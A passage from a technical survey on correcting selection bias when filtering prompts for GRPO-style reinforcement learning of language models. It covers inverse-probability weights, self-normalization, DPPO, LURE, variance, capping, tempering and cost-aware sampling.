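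The Hájek estimator, also called the self-normalized estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of N. With 521 low-scored prompts, that sum is 10,210 and the estimate is 73.0%. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) gives an example with ten items, one of which has an inclusion probability of 0.00001. If that item enters the sample, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate jumps from 0.8 to about 10,000. The self-normalized estimate stays near 1 because the item's huge weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

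Self-normalizing introduces a small bias, which shrinks in proportion as the expected sample size grows. The table shows approximate errors for the example pool, in percentage points, assuming independent selections and exactly measured pass rates. Each low-scored prompt is a tenth as likely as each high-scored one to enter the batch of 100.

| Estimate | Full pass, about 5,500 groups | Batch of about 100 groups |
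|---|---|---|
| Horvitz-Thompson | bias 0, standard error 2.0 | bias 0, standard error 16 |
| Self-normalized | bias −0.01, standard error 0.5 | bias −0.6, standard error 3.9 |

Self-normalizing often improves the estimate, but *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) notes that the improvement is not guaranteed. The ranking reverses when estimating the same pool's failure rate, which is 27.5%. Over a full pass, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate has a standard error of 0.1 points, while the self-normalized one still has 0.5. The heavily weighted prompts fail 5% of the time, so the number of them selected has little effect on the Horvitz-Thompson estimate. The GRPO gradient behaves more like the failure rate than the pass rate, since most low-scored prompts contribute nothing to it. In any one batch, dividing the gradient by the sum of the weights changes the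 length of the step but not its direction.

For reported statistics, the predictor itself can reduce the noise. Dagdoug and Haziza describe a difference estimator, which starts from a prediction m_i for every prompt and uses the sample only to correct the errors:

(1/N) · [Σ m_i over the pool + Σ (y_i − m_i)/π_i over the selected prompts]

This estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the predictions are, provided they do not use the current batch's results. When the predictions are good, the corrections and the noise are both small. Setting every prediction m_i to 1 gives 100% minus the estimated failure rate, which explains why calculating the pass rate that way is so precise here.

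### Importance-weighted active learning

In active learning, a program chooses which examples to send to a person for labeling, so it faces the same selection problem as a prompt filter. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) solves this problem by randomizing the choice. For each new example, the program computes a probability p from the example and all earlier labels. With probability p, it requests the label and stores the example with weight 1/p. Otherwise, it skips the example. It then picks the classifier with the lowest weighted loss. The same weight appears in recent theory, including *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026).

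The probability of requesting a label may depend on everything the learner has seen so far but not on the label itself. Given that history, the expected weighted loss on the next example equals the expected loss without selection. A prompt filter can likewise use all past rewards if it sets the inclusion probabilities before the new rollouts. Because the model changes at each step, the weighted sum is then unbiased only for the current model.

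If p never falls below a floor p_min, the learner converges to the best available classifier, but the guarantee allows for up to 2/p_min² times as many examples as ordinary supervised learning, or 200 times as many when p_min is 0.1. Beygelzimer and colleagues avoid this loose bound by setting p to the largest difference in loss among the classifiers still in contention. Any such difference divided by p is then at most 1, and p is low only when the label can hardly affect the choice of classifier, so no floor is necessary. A prompt filter still needs one because its predictor only estimates that a prompt's contribution is small and can't guarantee it.

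van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, describe two remaining weaknesses. A rare example with a large weight can dominate a small sample. They built a dataset with two dense clusters inside a ring of outliers, on which one type of classifier did consistently worse with the weighted sample than with a random one. They also found this failure hard to trigger on purpose. The other weakness is more general: weights restore the right proportions but not the missing detail. In the example pool, 500 low-scored prompts with a weight of 10 count for as much as 5,000, but the model still practices on only 500 different problems.

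### InfoBatch

*InfoBatch* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to supervised training. The trainer stores each example's most recent loss. At the start of an epoch, it drops each example with below-average loss with probability r, usually 0.5, and multiplies the gradients of the low-loss examples it keeps by 1/(1 − r). Dropped examples keep their old loss as a score. The losses come from ordinary training, so scoring takes almost no extra computation.

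With r = 0.5, survivors in the low-loss group count double. If that group contains half of the data, an epoch has 25% fewer updates, but each update's expected gradient is a third larger, so the expected total movement stays about the same. This reasoning applies to plain gradient descent, but Adam would cancel most of the increase in gradient size.

An example dropped near the end of training may not get another epoch to return, so InfoBatch stops dropping examples for the last eighth of training. Qin and colleagues report savings of 40% on several image tasks and 20% on fine-tuning a language model to follow instructions, without loss of accuracy.

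### Drawing without replacement

InfoBatch decides on each example separately, but many prompt samplers fill a batch one prompt at a time, without repeats. Let q_m be the probability of picking the prompt chosen at draw m, given the earlier draws. Weighting each chosen prompt by 1/(N·q_m) then gives a biased average, because prompts that have already been picked can't be picked again. For example, suppose a sampler draws two prompts from three, with first-draw probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each prompt should count for a third of the average, but with these weights they count for 0.23, 0.28 and 0.32.

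Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, correct this with an estimator called LURE. After draw m, the trainer already knows the values of the first m − 1 prompts, so only the rest of the pool needs estimating. The quantity

a_m = y_m / (N·q_m) + (1/N) · (sum of the earlier values)

is therefore an unbiased estimate of the pool average for every m. LURE combines these estimates so that the expected weight doesn't depend on the order of the draws. For M draws, the weight on draw m is

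v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1)·q_m) − 1]

and the estimate is the plain average of v_m·y_m. If the draws are uniform, or if the batch contains the whole pool, every weight is exactly 1. In the example with three prompts, drawing the likeliest prompt first and the least likely one second gives weights of 0.78 and 2.

For a batch of 100 from a pool of 10,000, LURE changes the weights by only about 1%. It matters more when the batch is a large part of the pool or of a small category. LURE requires only the probability of each draw, which a softmax sampler can compute directly. The overall inclusion probabilities for such draws, by contrast, have no simple formula. The model must stay the same for all M draws, so the trainer can apply LURE within a batch but not across training steps.

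### How DPPO prunes and reweights

In March 2026, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization*, applied nearly the same rule as InfoBatch to GRPO. Their method, Dynamic Pruning Policy Optimization or DPPO, works as follows:

1. In the first epoch, the trainer generates a group for every prompt and stores the group's average absolute advantage as the prompt's score. A silent group scores zero.
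2. In later epochs, it ranks the prompts in each batch by their scores and marks the lowest 50% as candidates for pruning.
3. It removes candidates with probability r_q before generating any rollouts.
4. It generates groups for the remaining prompts and updates their scores. Removed prompts carry their old scores forward.
5. It multiplies the gradient of each remaining prompt by C_q/(1 − P), where P is the prompt's pruning probability and C_q is the share of prompts that remain.

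With r_q = 0.9, the trainer keeps the top half and a tenth of the bottom half, so C_q is 0.55. Prompts in the top half have P = 0 and a factor of 0.55. Surviving candidates from the bottom half have P = 0.9 and a factor of 0.55/0.1 = 5.5. This is the same selection as in the example pool, where the weights were 1 and 10. The trainer averages over the remaining prompts, so multiplying by C_q turns that average into a sum divided by the original number of prompts, as Horvitz and Thompson require. With r_q = 0.5, the factors are 0.75 and 1.5.

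Carrying an old score forward adds no new information about the prompt, though Zhu and colleagues present this step as what prevents permanent pruning. Prompts return because pruning is random, or because other prompts' scores fall below theirs. Training lasts 15 epochs, 14 of them with pruning. With r_q = 0.9, a prompt that stays in the bottom half throughout has a 23% chance of producing no groups after the first epoch.

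The published pseudocode also differs from the proof, in which the trainer prunes each candidate with probability r_q. The pseudocode instead removes a fixed number of candidates, r_q times the total, rounded down. Removing that many at random is valid and less noisy, but the weight should then use the share that actually survived. With hundreds of candidates in a batch, the rounding hardly matters.

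It matters a lot for the second part of DPPO, which prunes single rollouts after generation to save time in the gradient computation. Within each group, rollouts whose absolute advantage is at or below the group's average are candidates for removal, and the trainer removes a share r_o of them. The experiments use groups of five. If four answers are correct and one is wrong, the advantages are 0.5 and −2, so the four correct answers are candidates. With r_o = 0.9, the pseudocode removes three of them, because 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 is rounded down. Each correct answer therefore survives with probability 1/4, but the formula uses 1/10, so the surviving one gets a factor of 4 instead of 1.6. Code that follows the pseudocode is biased toward the majority answer here, and dividing by the true surviving share would fix the bias.

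### DPPO's accuracy and speed

The table gives Zhu and colleagues' results on the MATH dataset with both pruning rates at 0.9.

| Model | GRPO accuracy | DPPO accuracy | GPU hours, GRPO | GPU hours, DPPO | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77.00% | 80.15% | 137 | 58 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.42% | 79.12% | 137 | 72 | 1.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.43% | 83.73% | 204 | 79 | 2.57 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 82.17% | 85.52% | 414 | 85 | 4.87 |

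On grade-school problems from GSM8K, accuracy changed by less than one point in either direction, and training ran up to 2.65 times as fast. Prompt pruning accounts for only part of the speed-up, because DPPO also prunes rollouts and packs short prompts together to use the hardware more fully. With prompt pruning at 0.5 and no rollout pruning, the 4-billion-parameter model trained 1.34 times as fast as under GRPO and scored 77.65% on MATH.

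Zhu and colleagues also compared DPPO with GRESO, the filter that skips prompts at random but applies no weights. For the 4-billion-parameter model, DPPO averaged 36.8% on six mathematics benchmarks, GRESO 35.1% and GRPO 33.4%, and the two filters were almost equally fast. About two-thirds of DPPO's lead over GRESO comes from the AIME 2024 contest, where DPPO produced 21 correct answers out of 120 and GRESO produced 13. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model look similar, but its published scores on two AIME contests match the smaller model's exactly for all four methods. That is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the results for the larger model add little evidence.

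Unbiasedness does not easily explain the gains over GRPO. Training with a noisier but unbiased estimate of GRPO's gradient should give about the same accuracy, not three points more. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to the focus on informative prompts, but the weights are meant to cancel that focus. Their ablations never remove the weights, so the results show that the full method works but not what the weights contribute.

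Their training curves also show selection bias. Average training reward was lower with heavier pruning, which they attribute to the kinds of prompt that remained. Weighting the logged rewards by the same factors would have made the curves comparable.

### Where the weight goes in the loss

GRPO usually borrows its objective from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). For each token, let ρ be the probability of that token under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it, and let A be the rollout's advantage. The trainer maximizes

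min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip limits ρ to a range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Once ρ has moved past the limit in the direction that the advantage favors, the gradient is zero. This keeps a single batch from changing the model too much.

Let L_i be the average of this expression over all tokens and rollouts of prompt i, minus the KL penalty if there is one. The prompt weight multiplies the whole of L_i:

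(1/B) · Σ w_i · L_i

where B is the number of prompts in the batch and w_i is the factor that DPPO uses, C_q/(1 − P), or more generally the average inclusion probability divided by π_i. If B varies, the trainer should divide by its expected value, unless the weights contain the realized share, as DPPO's do.

Putting the weight inside the clipped ratio seriously distorts the gradient. At the first update ρ is 1, so a weight of 5.5 makes the product 5.5, far above the limit of 1.2. For a correct answer, the expression is clipped to the constant 1.2·A, which has no gradient. For a wrong answer, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the gradient is 5.5 times its normal size. With a weight of 0.55, only correct answers produce a gradient. The model would then learn only from correct answers on high-scored prompts and only from wrong answers on low-scored ones.

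Multiplying the rewards by the weight has no effect, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which grows by the same factor. Multiplying the advantages after that division works, because a positive factor can be moved outside the minimum in the clipped objective. If the loss includes a KL penalty, that term must be multiplied by the weight separately.

Some trainers average the loss over all tokens in the batch, so prompts with long answers count for more. To estimate the same average for the pool, the trainer has to divide the weighted sum of token losses by the weighted number of tokens. This self-normalized estimate has a small bias.

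### Steps that break exact unbiasedness

The proof covers a weighted sum for a fixed model. A real optimizer transforms that sum in several ways that make the expected update differ from the one the full pool would produce.

PPO clipping is the mildest of these problems. For a fixed model, the weighted average of clipped objectives is still an unbiased estimate of the pool's clipped objective, which is a different target from the plain policy gradient. The estimate can become biased when the trainer makes several updates from one batch, because after the first update, both the model and the set of tokens that clipping affects depend on which prompts the trainer selected. Zhu and colleagues leave clipping out of their proof because they say it is rarely active when steps are small.

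Gradient-norm clipping shrinks the entire gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit. Rare prompts get large weights, which make gradients longer, so clipping acts most often on batches that contain them. Suppose nine batches in ten have a gradient of length 1 and the tenth, which contains a rare prompt, has a gradient of length 5.5, all in the same direction. The average is 1.45. A limit of 2 shortens only the tenth batch's gradient, which lowers the average to 1.1.

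Inverse-probability weights correct the average gradient, but Adam partly undoes the correction because it divides each parameter's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient. If only low-scored prompts affect a parameter, its gradient might be 1 in every batch without a filter. With a filter and weights, it might be 10 in one batch out of ten and zero in the others. The average is 1 in both cases, but the divisor rises from 1 to about 3.2, so Adam moves the parameter about a third as far.

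Normalizing over the batch makes each prompt's contribution depend on the others. GRPO's own normalization avoids this because it uses only the rewards within one group. Some related algorithms subtract the mean of the whole batch's advantages and divide by their standard deviation. In a filtered batch, both statistics reflect the selected prompts rather than the full prompt distribution, and weighting the loss afterward doesn't correct them. Calculating the mean and standard deviation with the prompt weights removes most of the error.

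### Prompt weights and policy ratios

Training code for language models already uses importance weights, but for a purpose other than correcting for prompt selection. In *Rollout Correction*, a guide to the open-source training library verl, Li (2025) distinguishes three versions of the model: one that generates the rollouts, one that serves as the reference for the PPO ratio, and one that is being trained. The first two can differ even when their parameters are identical, because the generation software may use a different numerical precision from the training software.

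| Factor | What it corrects for | Applies to | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt weight | Unequal selection of prompts | Whole prompt | 1/f for an exploration floor f |
| Reference model / generating model | Differences in software, or rollouts from an older model | Token or response | Cut off at 2 by default in verl |
| Current model / reference model | Updates since the start of the step | Token | Clipped to about 0.8–1.2 |

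Both policy ratios compare the probabilities of a response given its prompt. They don't depend on how often the trainer selects the prompt, so they can't correct for a filter's selection bias. Li lists curriculum learning among the situations where the library's corrections help, but they can't correct for a curriculum that changes only which prompts enter the batch.

A trainer that needs all three factors can multiply them together, but it has to apply each limit before multiplying by the prompt weight. If verl's default cutoff is applied to the product, a prompt weight of 5.5 becomes 2. Another verl option sets weights outside a range such as 0.5 to 5 to zero, which would remove the prompts that the floor is meant to keep. The library can also rescale the policy ratios to average 1 in each batch, and including prompt weights in that step would make them self-normalized.

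### Selecting rollouts within a group

One weight per prompt is enough when the trainer selects whole prompts, but not when a program starts all the rollouts in a group, predicts partway through which will be useful, and finishes only those. Each advantage compares a rollout with the others in its group, so leaving one unfinished also changes the advantages of the finished ones.

Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, make this precise for a relative of GRPO that compares each reward with the average of the other rewards in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Let s_i be the gradient of the log-probability of rollout i. The advantage of rollout i is

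r_i − (average of the other rewards) = (1/(G − 1)) · Σ (r_i − r_j), summed over j ≠ i

so the average over the group of each advantage times s_i is

(1/(G(G − 1))) · Σ (r_i − r_j)·s_i, summed over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j

Each unordered pair appears twice, once as (r_i − r_j)·s_i and once as (r_j − r_i)·s_j. Adding these gives (r_i − r_j)(s_i − s_j). There are G(G − 1)/2 unordered pairs, so the gradient equals the average over pairs of

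h_ij = ½ (r_i − r_j)(s_i − s_j)

A pair with equal rewards contributes nothing, which is why a silent group has no gradient.

The trainer can calculate h_ij only if it finishes both rollouts i and j, which happens with joint inclusion probability ρ_ij. Dividing each observed h_ij by ρ_ij, summing the results, and dividing by the number of pairs in the full group gives an unbiased estimate, by the same argument as for prompts. If the program decides on each rollout independently, ρ_ij = π_i·π_j.

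If a group has one correct and one wrong rollout, and each finishes independently with probability 0.5, both finish only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, there is no pair to compare. Weighting by the inverse probability that a single rollout finishes, 1/0.5 = 2, gives half of the correct gradient on average, while weighting by the inverse probability that both finish, 1/0.25 = 4, gives all of it.

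Finishing a fixed number of rollouts changes the joint probability that any two will finish. If a program finishes exactly four of eight rollouts, chosen at random, each has a probability of 0.5, but a pair has a probability of (4 × 3)/(8 × 7) ≈ 0.21, instead of the 0.25 that independent selection would give. Selecting one rollout makes the others slightly less likely to be selected. *Doing well with less!* (Davy, Clémençon and Laclau, 2026) notes that most designs with a fixed sample size have this property. Redrawing whenever fewer than two rollouts would finish also changes the joint probabilities, so the program has to either recalculate them or skip the redraw and accept an occasional zero gradient.

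Several common cases don't need joint weights. If the trainer drops rollouts only after computing advantages for the whole group, as DPPO does, each remaining term is already fixed and an ordinary weight is enough. If it sets the number of rollouts before generation, such as four for one prompt and eight for another, the average over the available pairs is already unbiased. If it selects whole prompts, all pairs in a group enter together with probability π_i, so a single weight of 1/π_i is enough for the group.

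Joint weights are only approximately correct for full GRPO, because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the same rewards as the numerator, and the expected ratio differs from the ratio of the expectations. The standard deviation is especially unreliable when a group has only a few finished rollouts. The derivation also assumes independent rollouts. If two rollouts branch from the same partly written answer, they share the gradient of the common part, which cancels in s_i − s_j, so the model gets no training signal for that part.

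## What the weights cost in variance, and how to limit it

Inverse-probability weights remove the bias of a filtered sample but make its estimates noisier, because a few rarely selected prompts count many times over. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

where both sums run over the selected prompts. If all the weights are equal, the ESS is the number of prompts selected. If one weight dwarfs the rest, the ESS is close to 1.

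Survey statisticians express the same loss of precision as a design effect, the factor by which weighting inflates the variance. CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide for users of the R programming language, gives Leslie Kish's 1965 formula for it as 1 plus the squared ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean. Dividing the number of selected prompts by this factor gives the ESS.

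### Three floors compared

The filter keeps every high-scored prompt in the pool of 10,000 and gives it a weight of 1. It keeps each low-scored prompt with probability f and gives those it keeps a weight of 1/f. Over one pass, the weights average a total of 10,000 and their squares average a total of 5,000 × (1 + 1/f), so the effective sample size (ESS) is about 20,000/(1 + 1/f).

| Floor f | Groups generated | Effective sample size | ESS as a share of groups |
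|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,500 | 6,667 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 5,500 | 1,818 | 33% |
| 0.02 | 5,100 | 392 | 8% |

Lowering the floor from 0.5 to 0.1 saves 27% of the rollouts. Lowering it to 0.02 saves only another 7%, but the effective sample size (ESS) falls by 78% and standard errors more than double. At a floor of 0.1, the filter already skips nine in ten low-scored prompts, so a lower floor saves few additional rollouts, while the weights keep growing as 1/f, where f is the floor.

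*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) describes how this noise appears in training. A rarely sampled item is either missing from a batch and contributes no gradient, or present with a weight large enough to dominate the batch. The paper studies responses that a model writes with the help of hints, but the arithmetic also applies to prompts. With a floor of 0.02, about 92% of batches of 100 would contain none of the 200 mastered harmful requests in the example pool. When one appeared, it would supply about 13 times the category's average contribution. With a floor of 0.1, 70% of batches would contain none of these requests, and a single one would supply 2.75 times the average.

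### Why the formula overstates the cost for gradients

The ESS formula depends only on the weights. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) derives it by treating each item's squared distance from the average as unrelated to its weight. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) warns that the formula rests on many such assumptions and can be a poor approximation.

A prompt filter violates this assumption by design. It gives the largest weights to prompts it predicts will be silent, and a silent prompt adds nothing to the reward gradient, whatever its weight.

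Suppose every high-scored prompt is informative and so are 20% of the low-scored ones, about the share of once-silent prompts that became informative again in the measurements behind GRESO. Suppose also that every informative group has a gradient of length 1. The second moment is the average over the pool of the squared gradient length divided by the inclusion probability:

No filter: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

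Floor of 0.1: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.5

The weights therefore raise the second moment 2.5 times. If every low-scored prompt had a gradient of length 1, they would raise it 5.5 times, the same factor that reduces 10,000 prompts to an ESS of 1,818. The variance is the second moment minus the squared length of the average gradient, so both grow by nearly the same factor when individual gradients are mostly noise. A KL penalty also produces gradients in silent groups, so the smaller factor does not apply to its noise.

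Equal gradient lengths are a reasonable approximation for GRPO. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the squared advantages in any informative group add up to the group size G, whether one or four of eight answers are correct. If the log-probability gradients of individual responses have similar lengths and unrelated directions, all informative groups have about the same expected squared gradient length.

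The factor of 2.5 compares a filtered pass with a full pass, which takes almost twice as many rollouts. Multiplying by the share of groups generated gives a comparison at equal rollouts:

| Floor f | Second moment per pass | Second moment at equal rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform sampling) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.38 |
| 0.02 | 9.2 | 4.7 |

With a floor of 0.1 and full weights, the gradient is noisier than if the trainer spent the same rollouts on uniformly drawn prompts. In this model, weighted selection beats uniform sampling only when the floor is below 1 but above the share of low-scored prompts that are informative. A floor of 0.1 would therefore make sense here only if fewer than 10% of the low-scored prompts were informative.

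### The inclusion probabilities with the least variance

Let s_i be the root-mean-square gradient length of prompt i, meaning the square root of its expected squared length before any rollouts. The trainer wants to minimize Σ s_i²/π_i while the inclusion probabilities add up to the batch size B. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ π_i) · (Σ s_i²/π_i) ≥ (Σ s_i)²

and the two sides are equal only when π_i is proportional to s_i. In the example, s is 1 for a high-scored prompt and √0.2 ≈ 0.45 for a low-scored one. Each low-scored prompt should therefore have about 0.45 times the inclusion probability of a high-scored one. The second moment at equal rollouts is then 0.87, so even the best weighted filter saves only about 13% of the rollouts that uniform sampling needs for the same precision.

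Under the equal-length assumption, a prompt's inclusion probability should be proportional to the square root of the chance that its group is informative. A prompt with a 1% chance should still be included a tenth as often as one whose group is certain to be informative.

Several recent papers apply the same reasoning to the number of rollouts per prompt. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that this number should grow with the square root of a prompt's gradient variance, a rule known in survey statistics as Neyman allocation. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) shows that, for N prompts with gradient standard deviations σ_i and a total budget of B rollouts, this rule reduces the total variance from N·Σσ_i²/B to (Σσ_i)²/B.

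These rules need an estimate of the variance. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) predicts each prompt's success rate before generation and computes the variance from that. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) starts with a few rollouts for every prompt in the batch and gives more to those whose rewards vary most. The paper proves that a prompt's reward variance controls the size of its gradient, so the variance can be used in place of the gradient's size, which would take a lot of compute to measure.

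If the predictor is wrong, the probabilities will be too. *Cost-Aware Learning* (Mohri, Globerson and colleagues, 2026) shows that, when all groups have the same cost, using draw probabilities p′ instead of the best ones, p\*, multiplies the required number of draws by exactly Σ (p\*_i)²/p′_i. In the example, a floor of 0.1 takes 58% more rollouts than the best choice, and a floor of 0.02 takes more than five times as many. Setting the floor too high adds at most 15%, because the worst case is uniform sampling. A builder who is unsure of the predictor should therefore choose a higher floor.

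### Raising the floor or capping the weights

A higher floor reduces the variance without adding any bias, and its only drawback is the extra rollouts. *Stabilised weighted data subsampling for accelerated Bayesian inference* (2026) reaches a similar result for time-series models, where evaluating a late data point means working through the earlier ones. Its sampling probabilities fall with position up to a cut-off, then stay constant. The variance therefore grows at the same rate as under uniform sampling, but the estimate can still become unstable if the probabilities fall too steeply before the cut-off.

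Capping keeps the rollout savings but brings back bias. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) distinguishes two forms of capping, which either reduce a large weight to the cap c or set it to zero. With the first form, a prompt with inclusion probability π_i below 1/c counts for only c·π_i of its proper share. If the floor is 0.1 and the cap is 5, each low-scored prompt counts half as much as it should. With the second form, these prompts don't count at all, as if their inclusion probability were zero.

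The same paper points out that the bias from capping is small only if the values the capped weights multiply are small. For gradients, this means the low-scored prompts must really be uninformative. A cap is therefore safe when the predictor is right, but it weakens the protection the weights are meant to give when the predictor is wrong.

A cap on the weights can rise with the sample size, as in a truncation method by Ionides that *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) describes. The weights then have finite variance and the estimate converges to the right value, although the largest weights are biased downward. *Structured Neural SDEs for Functional Calibration* (2026) uses a cap of √n times the mean weight. It uses the known mean because very large weights would inflate the sample mean.

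For batches of 100, that cap is ten times the mean weight. With a floor of 0.1 it would change nothing, but with a floor of 0.02 it would cut the low half to about 39% of its proper share. The convergence result doesn't help a trainer whose batches stay at 100, because the cap stays at ten times the mean and the same bias recurs at every step.

### Raising the weights to a power

Tempering is a gentler option that replaces each weight w with w^β for some β between 0 and 1. Each prompt's total influence becomes proportional to π_i^(1−β), so β = 1 restores the pool and β = 0 leaves the filter's selection unchanged. The table shows one pass through the example pool with a floor of 0.1. The true pass rate is 72.5%, and each estimate divides by the sum of the weights.

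| Weights | Influence of a low-scored prompt | Estimated pass rate | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (10) | 1 | 72.5% | 1,818 |
| Capped at 5 | 0.5 | 65.0% | 3,214 |
| Power β = 0.5 | 0.32 | 60.8% | 4,331 |
| None | 0.1 | 54.1% | 5,500 |

The ESS is highest with no correction at all, so a high value is no evidence that an estimate is accurate.

Kim and Barke separate the error of a gradient estimate into a change of length, a change of direction and random noise. Capping or tempering the weights reduces the noise but changes the direction. If the two halves of the example pool had perpendicular gradients, a cap of 5 would rotate the average gradient by about 6 degrees, and dropping the weights would rotate it by about 10.

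Tempered weights have a history in reinforcement learning. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, trained agents on Atari games by replaying stored moves. The agent replayed a move with probability P(i) proportional to (|δ_i| + ε)^α, where δ_i is the error in the agent's last prediction for that move and ε is a small constant that keeps every probability above zero. The weight was

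w_i = (1/(N · P(i)))^β

with β rising steadily to 1 by the end of training. In the version with these probabilities, β started at 0.4. They reasoned that bias matters most near the end, because the agent and its data change quickly before then, and they presented this as a hypothesis. The median score over 57 games rose from 111% to 128% of human level. That result compares the whole method with uniform replay, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

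The schedule may suit prompt filtering less well. As a model improves, more of the pool becomes easy and gets a low score, so the schedule would reach full correction when large weights are most common. Schaul and colleagues also divided by the largest weight, so weighting could only shrink an update. A prompt filter should divide by the largest possible weight, 1/f, because the largest weight in the batch changes with the prompts selected.

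In *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026) correct for responses that an older version of the model generated. Their method automatically chooses the largest exponent for each group that keeps the ESS above a set share of the group size. They prove that, for a fixed exponent, the tempered weights are exact importance weights for a blend of the old and new models. With responses up to 32 steps old, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with TETPO averaged 44.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.3% for the best competing method.

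With a floor of 0.1 on inclusion probabilities, a target of half the batch gives an exponent of 0.78, which lowers the largest prompt weight from 10 to about 6. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues do not measure the bias that comes from small samples and from choosing the exponent with the same data it weights. A prompt filter can avoid the second part of this bias by computing the exponent from the whole pool, since it has all the inclusion probabilities before drawing the batch.

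### Self-normalization and smaller steps

Self-normalizing the weights brings back a small bias and can add noise to the gradient, as it does to the example pool's failure rate. *Structured Neural SDEs for Functional Calibration* reports the same problem for rare events, where heavily weighted samples that miss the event add to the denominator but not the numerator.

Silent prompts, which have no reward gradient, have the same effect. In a batch of 100 with a floor of 0.1, the weights add up to 182 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. Dividing by each batch's actual sum therefore changes the step length by about 14% from batch to batch, mostly because of silent prompts. Dividing by the expected sum avoids this variation.

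Another approach keeps the weights but lowers the learning rate when they are very uneven. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the ESS as a share of the batch by its value in ordinary training, and multiply the learning rate by the square root of the result. They also work with responses from older versions of the model. In their runs, a falling ESS preceded the collapse of training. Their full method, which also changes the baseline subtracted from rewards, matched the accuracy of ordinary training in about 42 hours instead of 105.

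For prompt weights, this adjustment can bring back bias. With a floor of 0.02, a batch of 100 prompts has an ESS of 100 if none are low-scored, but only about 8 if two are. The trainer would then take much smaller steps on the batches that contain low-scored prompts. Using the expected ESS for the whole pool avoids this by giving every batch the same step size.

### Stratified draws

Much of the noise in a weighted pass rate comes from the random number of low-scored prompts in each batch. The trainer can remove this noise by fixing the number, for instance by drawing 91 high-scored and nine low-scored prompts for a batch of 100. Each prompt's weight is then the size of its half divided by the number of prompts drawn from that half. With eight rollouts per prompt, the standard error of the pass rate falls from about 14 percentage points under 100 independent draws to about 1.6, with no bias.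 The gain is this large because all prompts within each half of the example have the same pass rate.

Systematic sampling does this almost automatically if the trainer shuffles each half separately and places one half after the other on the line. The low half then supplies nine or ten prompts, and every prompt keeps its exact inclusion probability. In one version of their replay, Schaul and colleagues similarly divided the stored moves into as many segments of equal probability as the batch had places, and drew one move from each.

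Stratification reduces gradient noise less, because most of that noise comes from the responses and from which low-scored prompts turn out to be informative. Fixing the counts does not control either source.

### Unequal costs

The square-root rule assumes that all groups cost the same, but long answers take more computation than short ones. Mohri and colleagues include this difference. The total cost of reaching a given accuracy is proportional to the second moment of a weighted draw multiplied by the average cost per draw:

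(Σ s_i²/p_i) · (Σ p_i c_i)

where c_i is the cost of item i and p_i its probability on each draw. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again gives the minimum, at p_i proportional to s_i/√c_i. A prompt whose answers are four times as long should be half as likely to enter the batch, if its gradient is the same size.

Ignoring how much compute each prompt takes can be worse than not filtering. Suppose half the prompts have gradients of length 1 and take 4 units of compute, and the rest have gradients of length 0.8 and take 1 unit. For the same accuracy, sampling in proportion to gradient length then uses about 5% more compute than uniform sampling, while the rule that accounts for compute uses about 4% less.

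Their method for language models, Cost-Aware GRPO, selects rollouts instead of prompts. The trainer generates every group in full, then draws rollouts for the update with probability proportional to |A|/√c, where A is the advantage and c is the number of tokens in the prompt and response. It weights each drawn rollout by the inverse of its probability. This saves computation in the update but not in generation, so it can't replace a filter that acts before the rollouts are generated. Such a filter could use the same rule if it predicted the gradient size and the length of the answers.

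| Model | Average accuracy, GRPO | Average accuracy, Cost-Aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 71.2% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 78.8% |

The smallest model matched GRPO's best accuracy on AIME problems with 28% fewer tokens in the update, and the largest did so with 51% fewer. The 51% figure overstates the saving because GRPO improved very slowly near its peak. The saving was 17% in a comparison designed to allow for this. The accuracy gains are small for the two larger models, and each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the same benchmarks. None of the ablations removed the weights, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the selection.

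Adding random noise to the advantages before computing the probabilities did little harm up to a noise variance of 0.1, but at a variance near 1 the method did worse than plain GRPO. Mixing in 1% uniform sampling limits the weights to 100, by the 1/e bound. On the smallest model, this raised average accuracy from 69.8% to 72.5% with dynamic sampling but lowered it from 74.0% to 72.9% without it.

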